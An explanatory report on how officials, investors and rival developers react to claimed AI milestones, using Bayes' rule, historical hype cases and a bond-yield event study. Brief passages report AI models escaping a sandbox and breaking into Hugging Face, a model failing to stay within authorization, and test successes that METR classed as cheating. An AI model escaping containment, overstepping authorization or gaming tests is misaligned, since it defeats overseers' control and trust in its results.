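# How governments, markets and rival developers respond to claimed AI capability milestones

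## What an announcement changes, and the possible responses

When an AI company announces that a new system has reached an important level of ability, governments, investors and rival companies have to decide whether to believe it and what to do. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that human-level AI had arrived, and Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The same day, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting (Bloomberg, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, 2026).

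Huang's statement was a much bigger claim than the Mythos announcement but drew a much smaller reaction, probably in part because nobody could act on it. Banks learned from the Mythos announcement that software they relied on might be open to attack, and officials could respond to that without taking any view about human-level AI.

### Terms

A capability milestone is a level of ability that observers treat as a threshold, such as matching human experts or automating AI research. A claim is a developer's public statement that it has reached one. Most important claims come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose models are among the most capable. Huang sells chips to these companies, so his remark was technically a supplier's endorsement. A developer made the same claim on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the company's president,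 Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era."

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, but stricter definitions differ. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Huang's test in March was whether an AI could create a billion-dollar company. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours, and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no generally accepted test and noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had named one. When a reporter asked Brockman whether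 OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). People can therefore agree about all of Astra's results and still disagree about whether OpenAI has built AGI.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building better successors with little or no human help. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026) that it had not reached this point, but that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. This milestone has no obvious moment of arrival. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, while people still chose most of the goals.

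Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment, with results that could support either optimism or scepticism. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off on an unproductive detour and showed its models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

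### Reaching, claiming, demonstrating, releasing

News coverage tends to conflate four events that can happen months apart or in an unexpected order. A developer reaches a capability when one of its systems can do the task. It claims the capability when it says so in public, demonstrates it when outsiders can check the claim, and releases it when customers can use it.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders thus learned of a capability from an accident. Later that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the Trump administration on the model involved, according to Constantin (2026) in *What OpenAI will show the White House this week*. OpenAI then slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, because it had concluded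 that the model's hacking ability might reach the level it labels "critical". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the model went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that OpenAI blocked the most advanced cyber capabilities for both groups.

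Astra's results in outside testing depended on the set-up. ARC Prize, which tests how well AI systems work out unfamiliar interactive environments, scored Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and at 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize cautioned that even a perfect score should not count as proof of AGI.

Within days of Brockman's claim, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society pointed out that, by the company's account, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. If that account is right, OpenAI already had more capable AI than it was releasing. At the end of September, the company canceled the release of a newer Astra model, saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization"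 (Parks 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

Different groups respond to different events in this sequence. A government may see a private demonstration weeks before the public hears a claim. Customers mostly care about the release. When a claim and a release fall on the same day, as they did with Astra, nobody can easily tell which one moved a share price.

### What others can do

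The possible responses come down to seven. Governments, companies and investors can combine them, and one government may well pursue several at once.

- Ignore: nobody changes a budget, a plan or a rule.
- Match or accelerate: rivals buy more chips, hire faster and bring releases forward, perhaps with public money.
- Change course: a rival drops its own approach and copies the one that worked, or moves to a part of the market where it can still lead.
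- Restrict or take control: a government limits who may use the system, or starts directing the company that built it.
- Bargain: companies or states offer limits on their own work in exchange for limits on others'.
- Slow or stop: a developer delays or withholds a system, or a government makes it do so.
- Sabotage: a rival state damages the project, by cyberattack or by force, to keep the leader from pulling further ahead.

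The first response narrows the options for later ones, most simply by leaving less time for them. Anthropic reported that the length of task AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If that rate holds, a government that takes six months to settle on a policy will face systems that can complete tasks about 2.8 times (2^(6/4)) as long as they could on the day of the announcement. Safety research has to fit into the same months, so a response that speeds up development leaves less time for it.

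Early decisions also determine, at least for a while, who controls the system. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to a small group of technology and finance companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their software before similar models became available. In June the US Commerce Department itself restricted access, ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Goldstein in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

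An announcement may also affect whether rivals will still cooperate. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which participants advised an imaginary US president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support after crossing a threshold that it claimed was AGI. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety would have given up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they thought AGI was. Because these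 were Americans in a role-play, the exercise is better evidence of how officials might reason than of what they would do. Even so, a government that began with the aggressive option would probably struggle to make a credible offer of cooperation a month later.

### Four expectations

People who have thought about a large AI claim expect quite different things to follow from it.

Some expect rivals to race harder, because being ahead is very valuable and nobody can be sure that a competitor has stopped. Anthropic has made much of this case itself, writing that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Goldstein adds that China is determined to erase the American advantage in computing power and is unlikely to join a pause. If this view is right, claims should bring forward spending and releases. The model updates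 that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced in the same week as Astra are weak evidence of this, because the companies must have been preparing them well before Brockman spoke.

Others expect states to take over. They think a system that can break into well-defended networks, or that might give its owner a lasting lead over other countries, matters too much to national security for a government to leave it under private control. The Commerce Department's order fits this view. Government help is weaker evidence for it. Participants in the RAND exercise often proposed capital investment, looser energy regulation and access to classified data, all of which would leave the company in charge.

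A more hopeful view is that a sufficiently frightening milestone would lead competitors to agree on limits, because it would make plain that losing control of AI would be bad for everyone. Anthropic wrote in June that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reported that by mid-September Altman was calling for "pacing". Anthropic says that methods for verifying a pause do not yet exist, and until they do, its offer commits it to nothing. It also thinks that a pause by one company alone would mostly change who is in front.

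Finally, some expect that people will absorb the claim and little will change. Siegler gave a cynical version of this argument in September, calling AGI a marketing term that OpenAI might as well use to its advantage, but the more careful version dates from nine years earlier.

### No fire alarm

In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room while smoke seeped in. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each person wanted to look calm, glanced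 at the others to see whether they were worried, and saw people who were also trying to look calm.

Yudkowsky observed that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. People still leave when an alarm rings because everyone then knows there may be a fire, and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He argued that there would be plenty of evidence that AGI was coming, but no signal that would create this kind of common knowledge.

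One of several reasons he gave is that an impressive feat can always be explained in a way that makes it seem less significant. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned mostly that a machine could play superb chess by narrow methods. The tasks that machines master first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so a sceptic who says "that turned out to be easier than we thought" will often be right.

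Progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and almost everyone else knows less. Even the best-informed can misjudge progress. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he ran one.

Yudkowsky also looked at what prominent researchers had said would convince them that AGI was near: seeing how to build it with current tools, no longer finding their work difficult, and being deeply impressed by a machine's conversation. He thought these conditions would hold only when AGI had more or less arrived. He expected the disagreement to last until very near the end and concluded, "You can either act despite that, or not act," a line that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) highlighted.

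One reader replied to Yudkowsky that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. If so, governments and companies could choose a milestone in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and rehearse what to do when a developer reaches it. This seems a fair amendment, since it suggests a remedy without disputing his account of how people behave when they haven't been drilled.

The events of 2026 fit the argument unevenly. The bank meeting in April looks rather like an alarm, since two senior officials made it respectable to worry, and by that Friday the Bank of Canada had met Canadian lenders about Mythos. But they were worried about hacking, while Yudkowsky was writing about AGI. His prediction about AGI has held up well so far. Brockman left his listeners to decide whether Astra qualified, and Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial motive for saying that it did. Some things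 did change, though. On the first trading day after Huang endorsed Astra, Nvidia fell 2%, but CoreWeave, a computing company closely tied to OpenAI, rose 15%. A Senate investigation of OpenAI also became public a week after the launch. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) gave the Hugging Face break-in as the background to the investigation, which may owe more to that than to anything Brockman said.

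### The main AI episodes, November 2022 to December 2026

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which has more than 100 million users by February.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI introduces GPT-4, and Anthropic introduces Claude.
- 22 March 2023: an open letter calls for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- 30 May 2023: hundreds of AI researchers and executives sign a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.
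- 20 December 2024: OpenAI announces o3, a reasoning model, months before releasing it.
- 20 January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a cheaply trained model, and a week later Nvidia's shares plunge.
- 21 January 2025: OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure.
- March 2026: Huang declares AGI on a podcast.
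- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic publishes its warning about recursive self-improvement.
- June 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class with added safeguards, and the Commerce Department orders it to cut off foreign nationals.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face.
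- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman says he believes the company has reached AGI.
- Early September 2026: OpenAI discloses a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.
- Mid-September 2026: Altman calls for slower, paced development.
- Late September 2026: OpenAI drops the release of a newer Astra model on safety grounds.
- 9 November 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2.

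## How a claim comes to be believed or dismissed

A developer that others believe to be ahead can raise money on better terms, hire researchers more easily and get a hearing from governments. It gets these benefits whether or not it is ahead, so its own claim to have reached a milestone is weak evidence. The problem is worse for AGI because there is no agreed test for it, so a company can announce AGI without making a claim that a later measurement could contradict.

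A developer's silence about a dangerous capability is also weak evidence that it lacks one. Since the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026, developers know that announcing such a capability may bring restrictions on selling it, so some may prefer to say nothing.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a claim should move someone who hears it:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the claim if true ÷ chance of the claim if false)

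The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer has reached some milestone, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that a developer that had reached it would announce it 90% of the time, and one that hadn't would announce it anyway 15% of the time. An announcement is then six times as likely if the developer has reached the milestone, so it raises the odds to 6 to 19, or a 24% chance. The official should take the claim more seriously but still think it is probably false.

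If checks by outsiders cut the chance of a false announcement from 15% to 1%, the ratio becomes 90, the odds become 90 to 19, and belief rises to about 83%.

Almost all of that gain comes from suppressing false claims. If every successful developer announced its success, but the false-claim rate stayed at 15%, a bare announcement would raise belief only to 26%. The starting point matters a great deal as well:

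| Belief beforehand | After a bare claim | After an outside check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 48% |
| 5% | 24% | 83% |
| 20% | 60% | 96% |

Reasoning correctly, somebody who initially gives the claim a 20% chance of being true will think it more likely true than false on the company's word alone, while somebody who starts at 1% will still be slightly doubtful after the check.

### Kinds of support

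Developers back their claims in several ways. I would be hard to fake some of these and easy to fake others; from easiest to hardest, the order is roughly this:

- Assertion: an executive states that the company has reached the milestone.
- Internal measurements: the company publishes figures that outsiders can't recompute.
- Benchmark scores: the company runs its model on a standard set of problems.
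- Outside testing: an independent group runs the tests and decides how to score them.
- Public release: anyone can try the system and report where it fails.
- Machine-checked proof: a small, trusted program verifies every step of a mathematical argument.

Benchmark scores depend on who ran the test and how. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored about 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had seen many of the problems. Fortune (2025) called this "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" and advised readers to scrutinize the company's next release very closely. When Epoch AI, the research group that curates FrontierMath, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because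 the public model was a different version and OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, but anyone who took 25% as the public model's score would have overestimated it by more than a factor of two.

Outside testers also have to make difficult choices about how to score results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that some of the model's successes involved what METR classed as cheating. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers the higher figure outside the range in which its test is reliable.

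Public release is more informative because millions of people look for weaknesses, though they can examine only the version the company chose to sell. Proof is the most reliable kind of support, but it establishes only a theorem. The largest claims are hard to judge mainly because the strongest kinds of support exist only for narrow results, so a claim of AGI has to rest on a mixture of weaker kinds.

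### Costly signals

When outsiders can't check a claim directly, they can look at what the developer gives up. A costly signal is an act that supports a claim because someone making a false claim would lose too much by doing it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973, using education as his example. An employer can learn something about a worker from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers find it harder to get one.

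When a company withholds a model it calls too dangerous to release, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026, that is some evidence that the company believes its claim, because withholding a model can mean losing sales. The evidence is weaker if the company loses little. It may lack the chips to serve the model to everyone, it may still sell access to a few large customers, and it gets a lot of publicity. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, citing fears of misuse, then released it that November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse in the meantime. Critics had called the delay a publicity stunt. OpenAI may well have been sincere, but the delay alone couldn't show that it was.

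Restrictions on research can also be less disruptive than they appear. In August 2026 OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analyzed fell by 59.2% over the following week. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the second figure, since it makes the company's restraint look like less of a sacrifice.

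Letting outsiders examine the system and publish what they find is a better signal, because it would soon embarrass a developer that was bluffing but does little harm to an honest one.

### Three earlier claims

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, by running a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Palladium prices rose. Utah's legislature voted $5 million for cold fusion research about two weeks later, and the university asked Congress for $25 million more. Other laboratories, working at first from sketchy accounts of the method, mostly failed to reproduce the effect. Another obvious objection was that fusion on the scale Pons and Fleischmann described should have produced enough neutrons to kill anyone standing nearby.

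Most physicists had stopped believing the cold fusion claim by the time the American Physical Society met in Baltimore at the start of May, less than six weeks after the announcement. A Department of Energy panel took until November to advise against special funding. Utah, which had committed its money before the experts reached a view, opened its National Cold Fusion Institute in August and kept it open until 1991.

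Google's claim of "quantum supremacy" took much longer to settle. In a paper in *Nature* on 23 October 2019, its researchers reported that their Sycamore chip had taken 200 seconds to do a calculation that would take the best conventional supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM, which built that supercomputer, had replied two days earlier, working from a leaked draft. It calculated that the supercomputer would need only two and a half days if it used disk storage as well as memory. Ivanka Trump, then a White House adviser, celebrated on Twitter that the United States had achieved quantum supremacy. Bitcoin fell by about 7% on the day the paper was published. Some traders blamed Google, since a large enough quantum computer could forge bitcoin signatures, and others blamed Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress about Facebook's planned currency.

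IBM never ran its method in full. The dispute over Google's 10,000-year estimate ended about two years later, when researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences did an equivalent calculation in roughly 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. Google's chip had worked as described, but the comparison with conventional computing was weak because nobody could know in 2019 how much conventional methods would improve. Claims that an AI system beats human experts have the same weakness whenever the experts' result depends on how much time and help they had.

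The third case lasted 25 days. On 22 July 2023 a group of South Korean researchers posted papers about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen that they believed could conduct electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. On 1 August shares of American Superconductor, which had no connection to LK-99, rose 60%. Shares of several small Korean companies rose by the daily limit. Governments mostly left the question to scientists, and a Korean society of superconductivity researchers set up a committee to test samples. The recipe was public, the ingredients were common and the compound took only a few days to make, so laboratories around the world and some amateurs tried it at once. Researchers traced the sudden drop in resistance to copper sulfide, an impurity, and a team in Stuttgart found that pure crystals of LK-99 were insulators. By 16 August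 *Nature* was reporting that LK-99 was not a superconductor.

In each case, prices moved before experts had finished checking the claim, and experts finished soonest when they could repeat the work cheaply. Claims about frontier AI will probably take longer to check, because a rival laboratory can't rebuild a model from a press release and may need a billion dollars of equipment to try.

### Declarations of AGI

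On 20 January 2025, amid rumors of an imminent breakthrough, Altman posted online that OpenAI had not built AGI and that his followers should cut their expectations a hundredfold. Three months later the company released o3, and the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog that he thought it was AGI. He didn't expect securities prices to move much, because investors had already priced in rapid progress. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, answered within days that o3 could do some things better than people and still fail a slightly altered version of a familiar riddle. He suggested calling it "jagged AGI".

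The 2026 statements came from more powerful people, Huang in March and Brockman in September, but listeners reacted in much the same way. They argued about the definition of AGI, and those who had doubted that it was near still did.

The US government then made the vocabulary less useful. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Developers usually keep that term for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who had said "AI" during a nationwide halt to flights in November. The order included no claim that any system had crossed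 a threshold. But if officials use the word for every chatbot, they will use it whether or not superintelligence exists, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the word gives a listener no evidence either way.

For several years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI gave a declaration of AGI legal consequences. Under the terms of Microsoft's 2019 investment, its commercial rights covered only technology developed before AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from that agreement onward. By 2023, according to documents reported by the news site The Information, the companies had agreed that OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That definition is measurable, at least in principle, but it has little to do with whether a machine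 can think.

OpenAI had an obvious motive to declare AGI early, since doing so would hurt Microsoft. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025 therefore required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

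The panel never had to judge a declaration. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a revised agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a cap. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. When Brockman made his statement four months later, OpenAI no longer stood to gain from it under the contract, and apparently no panel had to confirm it. The revision had therefore removed one reason to make a false claim, but also the only formal procedure for catching one.

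### The automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, three days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It meant a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. This claim was much clearer than Brockman's, but outsiders still couldn't check it because the evidence came from OpenAI's own records.

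Much of that evidence concerned how heavily researchers used AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and agents ran for a total of 3.1 workdays per workday of human labor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described that ratio as more than three days of research output per human day. But OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful.

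The figures on success bear more directly on the claim. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed their tasks, left out the uncertain cases, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't refute the claim, because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction, but it doesn't show how much direction a task of several days would need. OpenAI acknowledged that its researchers had more computing power than before, which makes the record number of experiments harder to interpret.



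## Interest rates: do investors expect AI to transform the economy?

Investors, like governments, can't inspect a developer's internal records, but they still have to price what AI may do. Economists have tried to infer investors' beliefs from those prices, and long-term government bond prices are probably the most useful for this.

A US Treasury bond pays fixed sums on fixed dates, whether or not OpenAI or Nvidia makes money. Its yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until the last payment, so the yield falls when the price rises. A share price can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they value future money more than before, and it is hard to separate the two. If AI news moves the yield on a thirty-year Treasury, investors have changed their minds about something broader than the AI industry.

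Ordinary Treasuries pay a fixed number of dollars, so their yields include compensation for expected inflation. The government also sells Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. TIPS yields are therefore close to the real interest rate, which is the return after inflation.

### What sets the real interest rate

Suppose someone is deciding whether to spend $100 now or lend it for a year. She would rather have things sooner than later, so she wants some interest for waiting. She also wants compensation for the small chance that a catastrophe will make the money useless before she gets it back. If she expects to be richer next year, an extra $100 will matter less to her then, so she wants more interest. But she doesn't know how rich she will be, and losing $1,000 would hurt her more than gaining $1,000 would help. That uncertainty makes savings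 more valuable to her, so she will accept slightly less interest.

If most people reason like this, the market rate settles where lending is just worthwhile:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, and δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make money useless. g is expected yearly growth in consumption, and σ is the uncertainty around it, measured as a standard deviation. γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. When γ is 2, consuming 1% more makes an extra dollar worth about 2% less. The exact form of the equation's last term assumes that growth rates follow a bell curve.

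A numerical example shows how much each belief affects the interest rate. It starts with impatience of 1%, no risk of catastrophe, expected growth of 1%, uncertainty of 2% and γ = 2.

| Change in beliefs | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.92% |
| Expected growth rises from 1% to 2% | 4.92% |
| Yearly risk of catastrophe rises from 0% to 1% | 3.92% |
| Uncertainty about growth rises from 2% to 10% | 1.00% |

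The relation is standard in economics. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied it to AI and pointed out that expecting either great wealth or death should raise interest rates, because both give people less reason to save. In their example, γ is 1 and impatience is 1%, so growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, their threshold for "transformative" AI that goes well, the rate would be 31%.

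A high real rate could therefore reflect either hope or fear among investors. In the extreme case, the two have the same effect, because an extra dollar is worthless both to someone who already has everything and to someone who is dead. But δ covers only outcomes that make money useless. If investors feared an AI-driven depression in which the Treasury still paid its debts, they would want more bonds, and rates would fall.

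Chow and colleagues also describe cases in which rapid growth wouldn't raise rates. People might care only about how much they consume relative to others, so growth that made everyone richer would leave an extra dollar as valuable as before. An extra dollar could also stay valuable if AI kept inventing new things worth buying. Even in these cases, expected extinction would raise rates.

They tested the link between growth and real interest rates with ten-year forecasts from up to 89 countries, and found that real rates tend to be higher where and when forecasters expect faster growth. This supports the link for ordinary changes in growth, but nobody has data on an economy about to grow by 30% a year.

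### What the level of rates can show

In a January 2023 online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely within that time or were badly wrong.

Rates have since risen a lot. By mid-August 2026, inflation-adjusted borrowing costs across major economies were at their highest in more than a decade (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). Around the start of October, the ten-year Treasury yield reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002. Some analysts lean towards the view that investors now expect transformative AI. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank suggested that investors may expect an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). In late September, Phillips (2026) wrote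 in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* that, by one measure, stronger growth expectations were the main cause of the surge.

But AI can raise yields even if bond investors expect nothing unusual from it. AI companies have been borrowing heavily to build data centers, and their bonds compete with the government's for the same buyers, according to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026). This borrowing shows what the companies believe about AI, or at least what they are willing to bet on it. Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed only about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, and gave inflation and government deficits as the main causes, The News International reported in *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

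In August, the economist Robin Brooks argued in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026) that US saving and investment data point overwhelmingly to government borrowing as the main cause of higher yields. AI shares then sold off in early November because investors were worried about tighter rules for data centers. Yields should have dropped if the building boom had been holding them up, but *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) found that they hardly moved. Three weeks earlier, though, the ten-year yield had fallen nine basis points in a day, to 5.10%, despite two worse-than-expected inflation reports. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributed that fall to fears about AI and growth.

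Neither episode is strong evidence, because many things move bond yields in any given week. Averaging yield changes across many pieces of AI news with known dates should work better, as long as the other news is unrelated and mostly cancels out.

### Thirty model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by the economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025), uses an event study, which compares how prices move around dated events with how they move at other times. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four developers because their models ranked most consistently near the top of a public leaderboard.

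On average, Treasury yields fell around the releases, by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation can't account for the whole change. Under the relation, yields should rise if a new model makes investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. Andrews had thought any effect would probably be a rise in growth expectations, and he called the decline "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*.

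The yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Investors may have heard about the models from people with early access. The evaluator METR had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. But a week of early access doesn't explain a decline that begins two or three weeks ahead, and an unrelated cause that happened to precede several releases would produce the same pattern.

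The release dates are also clustered. Sixteen of the 30 fall in 2025, so every trading day that year was within six weeks of a release, and none could serve as a comparison. Andrews and Farboodi handled the overlap with a regression that treats each day's change in yield as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. They acknowledge that this works properly only if every release has the same effect.

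These are release dates, so the results show how bond yields move when outsiders get evidence. The sample ends before Huang and Brockman declared AGI, and it can't show how yields respond to a claim without evidence.

### Good news and bad news

Because a new model can disappoint, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, to separate disappointing releases from the rest. One question there asks when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, do well on knowledge exams and show general skill with robots. They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 days after it. The predicted date moved earlier around 17 releases, which they counted as good news about the pace of progress, and later around the other 13.

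Yields fell mainly around the 17 good-news releases and didn't move by a statistically significant amount around the rest. The more a release brought the forecast forward, the more long-term yields tended to fall. That pattern was strong over the 30-day window but weak over one twice as long.

Yields didn't rise on bad news, which is odd if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi tentatively suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. Metaculus also has a question on whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, and the average forecast probability rose by 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the others. Almost all of these changes date from 2022 and 2023, though. The forecast has been above 95% since the autumn of 2023, which leaves little room for it to rise.

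### Could it be chance?

With only 30 events, a few coincidences could produce a large average. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran a permutation test. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of releases in each year, and repeated their calculation on each set. If yields rarely moved as far around the random dates as around the release dates, chance is a poor explanation for the result.

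The test treats release dates as random within a year, but developers often rush out a model just after a rival releases one. A second method keeps the real dates and shifts the whole history of yields forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. It makes no assumption about how developers time releases, but it requires many months of later data, so it excludes releases after 7 July 2025.

The table gives the p-values for Treasuries and TIPS together, corrected for the number of maturities tested. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect and the test's other assumptions held. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

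| Releases | Random dates, ±15 days | Random dates, ±30 days | Shifted yields, ±15 days | Shifted yields, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 good-news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 bad-news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for a decline after good-news releases is fairly strong over the shorter window. The evidence that the decline lasts six weeks is weaker, because the longer window includes more unrelated news.

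Andrews and Farboodi then tested whether the result for the good-news releases depended on a few dates or on other events. GPT-4 and the first Claude, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which would have moved yields on its own. Leaving out any single date made little difference. Leaving out two or three never reversed the direction, but with some combinations the result was no longer statistically significant. At longer maturities, the result also held when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and news sentiment. The same was true when they drew their random dates only from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, inflation reports or Treasury auctions, in case developers were timing releases around such events.

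### What changed from the 2025 version

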